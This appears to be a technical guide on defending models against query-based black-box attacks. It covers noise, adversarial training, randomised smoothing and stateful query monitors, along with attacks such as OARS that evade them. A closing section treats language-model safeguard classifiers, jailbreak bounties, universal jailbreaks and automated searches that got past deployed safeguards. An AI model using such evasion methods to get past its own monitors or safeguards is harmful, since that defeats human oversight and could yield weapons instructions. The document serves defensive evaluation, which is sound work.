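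Repeating queries helped some attacks much more than others. With ten repeats per query and the same total of 10,000 queries, Square's failure rate on ImageNet fell from 35.3% to 17.1%. The failure rate of NES, which estimates gradients, rose slightly from 76.2% to 78.1%, probably because the repeats left too few queries for it to make progress.

The newer results of Dashtbani and colleagues make noise look like a weaker defense. They gave the Square attack 1,000 steps per picture on CIFAR-10, against input noise of 0.01. It succeeded on 57% of pictures with one query per step and 83% with ten. Successful attacks then took 1,829 queries on average instead of 48, so the noise made the attack need more queries but prevented few errors.

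Noise can even help an attacker who needs only one success. If noise makes a filter miss a forbidden picture once in 20 tries, the attacker can expect to get the same file through in about 20 uploads, without searching for an altered version, provided the flagged uploads don't get the account suspended.

To test noise as a defence, an assessor should let the attack repeat queries and count every repeat toward the query total. The assessor should then run the finished file through the system many times, since one success may have been luck. Running the same attack with the noise switched off shows how close the model's underlying errors are to the original input.

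### Noise fixed by the input

The owner can instead calculate the noise from the input and a secret key. The same picture then always gets the same noise and the same answer, so 270 identical queries reveal no more than one query does.

Fu and colleagues chose a fixed rule for their own defence because an attacker could get around a random one. If the service picked the high or low margin at random, an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared and then use only the larger, which shrinks when the true margin does. They estimated that this would take five queries on average when both values are equally likely, but the correct figure is three. An attacker could easily make either number of queries.

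An attacker can get around fixed noise by changing one pixel by the smallest possible step, which hardly alters the input but produces new noise, and then averaging over hundreds of such near-copies. The owner could prevent this by giving similar pictures similar noise. But the noisy model would then behave like an ordinary fixed model with a slightly shifted boundary, which a standard attack could search for.

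Fixed noise also makes a successful file more dependable for the attacker, because a file that works once will keep working until the owner changes the key. Under fresh noise, an input just across the boundary works only about half the time, so the attacker has to push it further. A test should include averaging over near-copies as well as exact repeats.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to remove the errors themselves. The owner trains the model on altered inputs that carry the correct labels, with this objective:

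$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum looks for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that gives the model f the largest error on input x with correct label y. The outer minimum looks for weights θ that keep even this worst error small on average. In practice, training alternates between the two:

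1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Change each image in several small steps along the gradient that raises the error, never going beyond ε.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the changed images.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

This pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. A decision-only attacker then has fewer small adversarial perturbations to find, however many queries they can make. But the search in the second step is only approximate, so some may remain.

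In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested how well such models resist black-box attacks. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and limited the change in each pixel value to 4/255. None of the 13 attacks in their first experiment succeeded on more than 17% of pictures against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Most of the 13 were transfer attacks, and only one, SignFlip, was decision-only. The next table compares SignFlip with Square and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, most of which have full access to the model. Square and SignFlip could make at most 1,000 queries per picture.

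| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack | Square (scores) | SignFlip (labels only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

The SignFlip figures are encouraging but probably too low. SignFlip dates from 2020, and it was one of only two attacks that didn't exceed 40% even against an undefended ResNet-50. The AutoAttack figures show that many errors still exist, and a better label-only attack might find more of them. An owner who expects attacks to improve should plan with the AutoAttack figures.

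RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the share of pictures they still classify correctly under AutoAttack. When Djilani and colleagues chose their models, Swin-L led the ImageNet ranking with 59.56%, so even the top model failed on about four pictures in ten. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 18th with 34.96%. Newer models may have overtaken both, so an assessor should look up the current entries.

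A model's leaderboard rank can also be a poor guide to how well it resists a particular attacker. The second-place model, which scored 58.50%, combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It did worse than some much lower-ranked models against several transfer attacks, perhaps because the attackers' substitute models resembled its ordinary network.

Attackers can download robust models too. When Djilani and colleagues ran the BASES transfer attack with robust substitutes instead of ordinary ones, its success rate against a robust Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered the success rate from 81% to 18%. A test of a robust model should therefore include robust substitutes.

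The protection also depends on the limit ε. When Djilani and colleagues raised ε to 16/255, Square, SignFlip and a third attack each succeeded against standard adversarial training on more than 20% of pictures. The training doesn't cover larger or different changes, such as crops and overlays, so a test should include simple tricks like the line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across a digit.

Protecting a model against attacks may mean more mistakes for ordinary users. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a standard ResNet-50 classified 74.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while an adversarially trained one classified 61.6% correctly. At those rates, the robust model would make 133,000 more errors per million ordinary pictures, and the harm from those errors could easily outweigh the harm from rare attacks. Djilani and colleagues argue that very large models trained with extensive data augmentation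 no longer have to lose accuracy to become robust, but such models cost more to train and run.

Owners can combine the method with noise. When Qin and colleagues did this, the Square attack's failure rate against the robust ResNet-50 rose from 15.9% to 38.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell further, to 58.15%.

### Randomised smoothing

A better attack might still succeed after adversarial training, whereas randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the standard form of randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of each input, adds separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each value in every copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

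Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 size below R can then change the answer, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

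$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The guarantee comes from how much two clouds of noise overlap. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, most of the noisy copies the system might draw around the new input could also have come from around the old one. The winning label can therefore lose only a limited share of the vote. The worst case is a model with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For a shift of length d, the winner's share falls at most to

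$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

At d = 0.64, this is Φ(0), or 50%, and the runner-up could have risen to 50% as well. A shorter shift can't produce a tie.

The proof covers every shift of that length and every model with those probabilities. No adversarial example exists within the radius, so knowing the weights, using a better search method or making unlimited queries doesn't help the attacker find one. Fu and colleagues list randomised smoothing among methods that often fail under adaptive attacks. That may be true of noise used without a certificate, but it can't be true of a correctly calculated radius.

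However, the radius is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an L2 distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.0017, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit file. Many of the decision-only tests described earlier allowed an L2 distance of 10, about 16 times as much. The guarantee also doesn't cover a crop, a rotation or a visible sticker unless the total change is smaller than R. More noise could give a larger radius, but it hides details the model needs, so accuracy falls and pA may fall with it.

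The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A filter that wrongly passes a forbidden picture can have a certified radius around that picture.

In practice, the owner has to estimate pA from a finite number of noisy copies. Suppose the model gives them all the same label and the owner accepts a 0.1% chance of overestimating pA. With 100 copies, the owner can claim only that pA is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 when σ is 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the limit rises to 1.60. Each copy takes another pass through the model, so using 10,000 can be far too slow or expensive for a busy service.

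Smoothing's vote gives a decision-only attacker steadier answers than adding noise once does, and Qin and colleagues argue that this helps the attacker estimate gradients. Outside the certified radius, a smoothed model may therefore be easier to search than one that returns a single noisy reply.

An assessor should report the share of test inputs that are both correct and certified at the radius the threat model requires. Running an attack inside that radius is also useful, because a success would usually mean a programming mistake, such as a service that votes over fewer copies than the certificate assumes.

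### Fewer errors or a more expensive search

Only adversarial training and randomised smoothing reduce the number of errors an attacker could find within the stated limit. An owner can add the other changes to make a search take more queries, but should judge them by query curves, because their effect may disappear when attacks improve.

| Change | Effect on errors | Effect on a decision-only attacker | Cost to ordinary users | Most important test |
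|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or rounding scores | None removed; score-based search costs more | None | Less information about confidence | A strong label-only attack |
| Distorting scores | None removed; score-based search costs more | None if the top label stays the same | Less reliable confidence | Adapted score-based attacks and a label-only attack |
| Fresh random noise | Few or none removed; search costs more | Needs many repeats near the boundary | Some wrong or inconsistent answers | An attack built for noisy answers, counting all repeats |
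| Noise fixed by the input | Few or none removed; search may cost more | Exact repeats are useless, near-copies may work | Some wrong answers | Averaging over near-copies |
| Adversarial training | Many removed within the trained limit, without a guarantee | Has fewer small perturbations to find | Often lower accuracy; costly training | Full-access attacks, robust substitutes and other kinds of change |
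| Randomised smoothing | All changes of answer ruled out within R, apart from a small chance of a false certificate | Can't succeed within R; gets steadier answers outside it | Many passes per input; lower accuracy at high noise | Share of inputs both correct and certified |

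## Monitoring queries over time

Adversarial training, smoothing and noise all treat each query on its own. An owner can also use stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones to look for the pattern of a search for adversarial examples. Stateful detection doesn't make the model harder to fool, so it has to stop the attacker before the search succeeds.

### Why a search leaves a trace

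A decision-only attacker learns so little from each query that a search usually needs many near-copies of one image. HopSkipJump, for example, tests random variations of an image to estimate a single direction. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran eight query attacks on an ImageNet model, including six that used only labels. The average distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two random benign images.

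An attack without a search leaves no such trace. A transfer attack may need only one upload, and a spammer who tries a few crops behaves much like an honest user who edits a photo before posting it.

### Comparing queries within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector that keeps a separate history for each account. It handles a new query in five steps:

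1. Encode the picture. A small neural network turns it into 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar numbers.
2. Find the 50 most similar queries among those that the same account sent earlier.
3. Average the distances between the new query and these 50.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.
5. After an alarm, clear the account's history and cancel the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries.

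The alarm condition is

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left\|E(x)-E(x_{(i)})\right\|_2 < \tau$$

where E is the encoder, x is the new query, x₍ᵢ₎ is its i-th nearest earlier query and τ is the threshold.

Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but a slight rotation changes nearly every pixel value and leaves the content intact. The team therefore trained the encoder on two kinds of pairs. One pair consisted of a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, with encodings e₁ and e₂. The other consisted of two unrelated pictures, with encodings e₃ and e₄. Training reduced

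$$\|e_1-e_2\|^2+\max\left(0,\;m^2-\|e_3-e_4\|^2\right)$$

which pulls the copy towards its original and pushes the unrelated pictures apart until they are a distance m from each other. The team then set τ so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise an alarm if a user sent them all in random order.

Two label-only attacks that had to produce one chosen wrong label still succeeded every time. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Since the attacker loses an account with every alarm, attacking one picture would take hundreds or thousands of accounts.

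Both results work out at one alarm per 51 queries. The detector can't raise alarms more often, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again after each alarm. The number of accounts an attack needs is therefore its number of queries divided by 51, which falls as attacks become more efficient. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, later ran newer attacks against the same detector. HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts to produce a chosen label. SurFree, a label-only attack that doesn't estimate gradients, needed three to produce any wrong label. An attack that took about 20 queries, DPAttack's median on commercial services, would finish before the detector could raise its first alarm.

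A detector that compared fewer neighbours could react sooner. But Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that it would need a much tighter threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, which would leave the attacker more room to vary the queries.

Li and colleagues objected that attackers can open new accounts cheaply. In one of their traces, an attacker who opened a new account after every alarm got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector stopped about 1% to 2% of queries and didn't lower the success rate of any attack.

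### Comparing fingerprints across all accounts

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues proposed instead, ignores who sent a query. It compares each picture with everything the service has recently received:

1. Add a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value, wrap around at 255, and round the result down into bins 50 units wide. Most small perturbations disappear in the rounding.
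2. Write the rounded values in one long row and slide a window along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values each.
3. Hash every window. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the number to the input.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
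5. Look up each of the 50 in a table of earlier fingerprints. If any earlier picture shares more than 25 of them, reject the query.

The first step computes

$$Q(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{(x+\text{salt})\bmod 255}{q}\right\rfloor$$

with q = 50. If a perturbation moves one value into another bin, it changes only the 20 windows that contain this value, and the other hashes survive. An outsider can't predict which hashes will be among the largest 50, so it is hard to know which part of the picture to change.

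Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image tasks. It detected every attack, typically after two to eight queries, though it needed 18 to 42 to detect the Boundary Attack. It flagged more than 96% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it flagged about 64% on small images and 95% on ImageNet. When the service rejected the flagged queries and the attackers kept going, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

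False alarms stayed below 0.1% on the four standard test sets but rose on more realistic images, to 0.37% for Flickr photos that shared a search term and 1.74% for frames from YouTube videos.

The team removed exact copies before calculating those two figures. It found about 1,000 copies per 80,000 Flickr photos, more than three times the number of false alarms. A service can usually answer an exact copy safely, but if it adds fresh noise to each input, repeats help the attacker, so the monitor has to count them.

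### Results against attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about the monitor can disguise queries so that they look unrelated, provided the model still gives useful answers to them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner called this query blinding and considered it the best strategy they had found against their own detector. Li and colleagues tried rotations, shifts, added noise and an attack designed around Blacklight's exact window and bin sizes. With the secret salt in place, the designed attack never succeeded. Its queries escaped detection but were too distorted for the model's answers to guide the search.

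A year later, Feng and colleagues showed that this evidence had been too weak. Their method, OARS, uses the system's rejections to learn how far apart queries must be to avoid detection, and adjusts an existing attack to keep just that distance, so the answers stay useful. The table gives success rates against Blacklight on 100 pictures per test, with the average number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

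| Label-only attack | Without adaptation | Adapted, CIFAR-10 | Adapted, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | 0% | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The zero success rates slightly exaggerate the benefit of adapting the attacks, because the unadapted attacks stopped at the first rejection. But Li and colleagues had let their unadapted attacks continue and also found no successes, so most of the difference probably comes from the adaptation. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 per picture at the prices of commercial services.

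Retuning Blacklight to treat less similar pictures as matches raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with PIHA, another fingerprint detector, still left the four label-only attacks with success rates between 63% and 91%. Text attacks can also evade Blacklight. It stopped an attack that replaces words in film reviews with synonyms, but an adapted version succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted version changed a fifth of the words on average, which might well make a reader suspicious. The 2026 study that introduced DPAttack reported a 0% detection rate for Blacklight.

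Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, argue that even a purpose-built attack is an incomplete test if someone chose its settings by hand. An attack's step length and its disguise interfere with each other, so the attacker has to tune them together, using the system's actual responses. They have a program do this by reinforcement learning, trying settings and keeping those that earn a higher reward. Such a program can adapt to a detector whose rules stay fixed, so the owner should retune the detector against the tuned attack and judge its performance after both sides have adapted.

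They report that their trained attacks beat Blacklight without needing rejections, and that their own detector, which gives misleading answers instead of rejecting queries, fully withstood OARS. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because OARS relies on rejections. Their trained attacks are the more demanding test, and they conclude that such attacks eventually get past any monitor that doesn't adapt.

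### Honest users who send near-duplicates

A monitor that looks for similar queries can't easily tell attackers from ordinary users who also send similar images. A shop's security camera sends almost the same picture all day. Photographers upload bursts, sellers photograph one shoe from six angles, and an app with a bad connection sends the same file again.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how well any such monitor can do. Suppose that it raises an alarm when two encodings are closer than a threshold. Their result amounts to

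$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;P\left(\|\delta\|\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-f}\right)$$

where δ is the random change between an attacker's queries, M is the average distance between two honest queries and f is the false-alarm rate. The constants K_U and K_L are the most and the least that the encoder stretches distances. To detect attackers who spread their queries more widely, the owner has to raise the threshold, and more honest pairs then fall below it.

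However, the formula is not very informative in realistic settings, because raising f from 0.1% to 1% increases the right-hand limit on distance by less than 1%. The team's experiments are more useful. With a million images from each of two datasets, Blacklight and PIHA could detect more attack queries only by raising more false alarms, and wider spacing between the attacker's queries worsened this tradeoff.

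A detector can also look at something other than similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, published in 2026, adds a second check to a Blacklight-style comparison. Once the system has collected at least 15 similar queries, it tracks the model's score for the class of the first picture through the sequence. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift. The system uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether successive scores are related, and raises an alarm only if they are. The owner can run this check even if the service never shows scores to users.

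The study compared the detectors on 100 attack sequences and 100 sequences from fixed cameras, for each of two models.

| Detector | Attacks detected (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Camera sequences wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 53 / 41 | 0 / 0 |
| Similarity plus score drift | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

This is a large improvement on camera pictures, but a scene that changes gradually, for example at dusk, could also make the scores drift. The second check detected attacks only after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, and the fastest current attacks may have finished by then.

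The evidence on adaptive attacks is weaker. OARS never beat the new detector's similarity check within 50,000 queries, but in the same experiment it never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either. Feng and colleagues had beaten Blacklight on 82% and 98% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the same two attacks, so the study's version of OARS was probably weaker than the original. The study also didn't test an attack designed to hide the drift in the scores.

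### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a service has a million accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. The monitor detects 95% of the attackers and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of honest accounts. That gives 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are real. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of accounts that belong to attackers.

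Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, which would still be about 9% if the monitor caught all 100 attackers. Cutting false alarms to a tenth, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 49%. If attackers adapted and the detection rate fell to 20%, only 20 of roughly 1,020 alarms would be real, or about 2%.

The example uses a false-alarm rate per account, but Chen, Carlini and Wagner reported rates per query, as did Li and colleagues. If an honest user sends 100 pictures and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. Across a million accounts, about 95,000 would have a false alarm, and only one flagged account in a thousand would be a real attacker's. False alarms probably cluster on fewer accounts, such as those with cameras, which lowers the total but gives the same customers repeated false alarms.

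### What an attacker learns from the response

| Response to an alarm | What the attacker learns | What happens to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the replies | Little at first, because busy servers also cause delays | Has to wait |
| Block the query | Which query was too similar, immediately | Gets no answer, and may get none on a second try |
| Give a misleading answer | Little, unless the attacker checks answers for consistency | Gets a wrong answer without knowing it |
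| Send the case to human review | Nothing, as long as the service keeps answering | Usually notices nothing, but a reviewer may see private pictures |
| Suspend the account immediately | That the latest queries raised an alarm | Loses the account |
| Suspend it after a random delay | Only that some earlier query raised an alarm | Loses the account |

Li and colleagues chose blocking because a false alarm then denies an honest user only one answer and because it works no matter how many accounts an attacker has. OARS exploits this choice by using rejections to measure the detector's threshold without penalty. Random delays before a suspension make that measurement less precise, but the attacker gets more answers in the meantime.

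Tsingenopoulos and colleagues favour misleading answers because they reveal less. When their detector recognises an attack query, the service returns the model's second-ranked label. This can work for a service that only labels pictures, but it is dangerous when the service also acts on the label. An upload filter that misleads someone by calling a forbidden picture harmless also publishes the picture, so the filter could safely mislead only by answering "forbidden". Feng and colleagues make a related point about random answers, which could give the attacker a wrong label for an unperturbed picture.

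Human review reveals the least to the attacker but needs staff. At ten minutes each, the 1,095 alarms in the example would take about 180 hours. The attacker's search also continues during the review, so a week-long review won't stop an attack that takes an hour.

Because false alarms are so common, it seems reasonable to slow an account after one alarm and suspend it only after several alarms or a review. On a content filter, any penalties for flagged queries apply in addition to these measures.

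A rate limit slows every user and works without a detector. If each account is limited to 100 queries per day, the original Boundary Attack, with 1.2 million queries, would take about 33 years from one account, and a RayS attack with 328 queries would take four days. An attack that needs 20 queries would stay under the limit. An attacker with a thousand accounts could cut the 33 years to 12 days, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the owner checks new accounts. Businesses that process many pictures will need a higher limit, which attackers may try to obtain.

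### Storage, privacy and owned devices

A monitor has to store a record of past queries, and keeping it longer makes it harder for an attacker to wait until it is deleted. Blacklight's fingerprints take up about 2 GB per million pictures. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook receives 300 million pictures a day, which would add about 600 GB of fingerprints daily. Searching them is fast, and the time per query hardly grows with the number stored. The detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner scales much worse if the owner pools all accounts to catch attackers who switch between them. With a million stored queries, it took 12 seconds to check one small picture.

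Li and colleagues expect owners to clear the store every day or two. An attacker could then pause after each rejection and resume after the next reset. In their test, the fastest unadapted attack, HopSkipJump, would have needed about three years with daily resets. At that pace, roughly one query a day, an attack that needs 20 queries would take less than three weeks.

Longer storage also increases the harm from a leak. Neither detector has to keep the pictures. Blacklight's salted hashes reveal little without the salt, although they let the operator see that two accounts sent nearly the same picture. Encodings keep more of the visual content, and someone who stole them together with the encoder might learn roughly what users had sent. The owner should decide in advance how long to keep the hashes or encodings, who may search them, and whether reviewers can see the original pictures.

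Like other controls on queries, monitoring fails when the attacker holds the device or a copy of the model, since the attacker can usually erase or bypass a monitor installed there. For products exposed in this way, the security case has to depend on the model and the rest of the system.

### Testing a monitor before relying on it

1. Run the monitor on real traffic without acting on its alarms. Count false alarms per account as well as per query, and report cameras, bursts and repeated uploads separately. This takes a large sample. Ten false alarms among 10,000 honest accounts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%.
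2. Estimate the share of real alarms from the expected number of attackers, and check that the staff can handle the total.
3. Attack the system with the monitor switched off, then on. Compare the success rates at each query budget, and count rejected queries and used accounts. The detection rate alone can mislead, since the 2019 detector raised alarms during every attack and every attack succeeded.
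4. Include attacks that need very few queries, and allow the attacker several accounts and enough time to outlast a reset.
5. Give the attacker the detector's full design except for secret salts, and let a program tune the attack against the live responses. Leave the chosen response switched on, because the attacker can learn from it.
6. Run the adapted attack against an older detector with published results. If OARS fails against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the test attack is too weak to say anything about a newer monitor.
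7. Retune the monitor, let the attack adapt again, and measure false alarms once more. Use the figures from the last round, with the settings that the service will actually run.

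## Safeguard classifiers on language models

An attacker wants an image classifier to output a wrong label, but usually wants a language model to write text that its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training. Training alone stops too few jailbreaks, so developers add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that check the conversation and block harmful content.

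An input classifier reads the prompt before the language model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. In both cases the user sees a one-bit decision, either an answer or a block. A refusal by the language model itself reveals the same bit. The operator can hardly hide the block, because honest users need to know why they got no answer.

### A reusable prompt instead of a small perturbation

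A jailbreak can have any wording and almost any length, whereas a perturbed image has to stay close to the original. A jailbreak's success depends on the content of the model's answers, and the attacker usually needs many of them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. The paper concentrates on these because a novice making a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. In its main test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so the paper assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step. If a process has ten independent steps, the chance of success at all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal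 jailbreak removes this protection because the same strategy works for nearly every step.

A universal jailbreak also changes how much work an attack takes. An attacker has to run a separate search for each of 1,000 pictures, but can reuse one universal jailbreak until the developer notices.

The nearest counterpart to perturbation size is how much a jailbreak degrades the model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks that disguised the text. An assessor should therefore grade how useful the answers are as well as whether they get past the classifier.

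### How the classifiers learn

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains its Constitutional Classifiers mostly on text written by a language model:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without refusal training writes prompts and answers for every category.
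3. The developers vary these by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks.
4. They add harmless prompts from contractors, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block whole subjects.
5. They fine-tune language models on the result to serve as the input and output classifiers, and choose the score at which each one blocks.

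The output classifier has the harder job, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The main part of its training objective adds up the errors of all these estimates:

$$\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

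Here t₁:T′ is the first T′ tokens of a T-token answer, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and L_BCE is the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the estimate passes the threshold at any token, the system stops the answer, but it can't retract what the user has already read.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a bug bounty company, to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an unguarded model's answer.

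None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard. Many of the best exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that earned points. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found a programming error outside the classifier that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

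The prototype resisted attacks, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which no commercial service could accept. The next version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless content. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, measured on 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions, so the added refusals would affect chemists more than the average user.

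In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered a second jailbreak borderline universal, because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer and rework the prompt for some other questions.

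Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and took no action against people who kept triggering them. But a real attacker could keep trying for months.

The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of everyone who took part, about 11 hours each, so they don't measure how long one attacker needs. Cunningham and colleagues later ran another bounty on a system with the same basic design, and participants found four attacks that got answers to all eight of its questions. They estimated that finding one took 27 hours on average.

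### The cheaper successor

That bounty exposed a weakness in judging prompts and answers separately. Some attackers hid a request inside harmless text, and others had the model answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

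Safeguard classifiers can use less compute by checking exchanges in two stages. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one only leads to a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model produces internally as it writes. Since the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. For one mid-sized open model, the team estimated about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines both judgements:

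$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each z is a logit. The combination works well because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that elicited answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

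| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly uses much less compute, but it reduces false refusals by less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of their other new designs had lower rates than the final one.

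The falling counts are also weaker evidence of greater robustness than they appear. If the final system had been no more robust than the first, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Participants also failed to find one for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for that version with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weaker evidence of security against specialist teams than against the bounty's participants.

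Computer Weekly reported that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

### Monitoring across many interactions

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had defeated two deployed safeguards, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The search's only feedback was whether each prompt got through. Each attack took over 600,000 queries, cost a few hundred dollars, and used accounts exempt from bans.

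The search took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Both companies have since developed countermeasures. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such attacks, and recommends that operators look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately.

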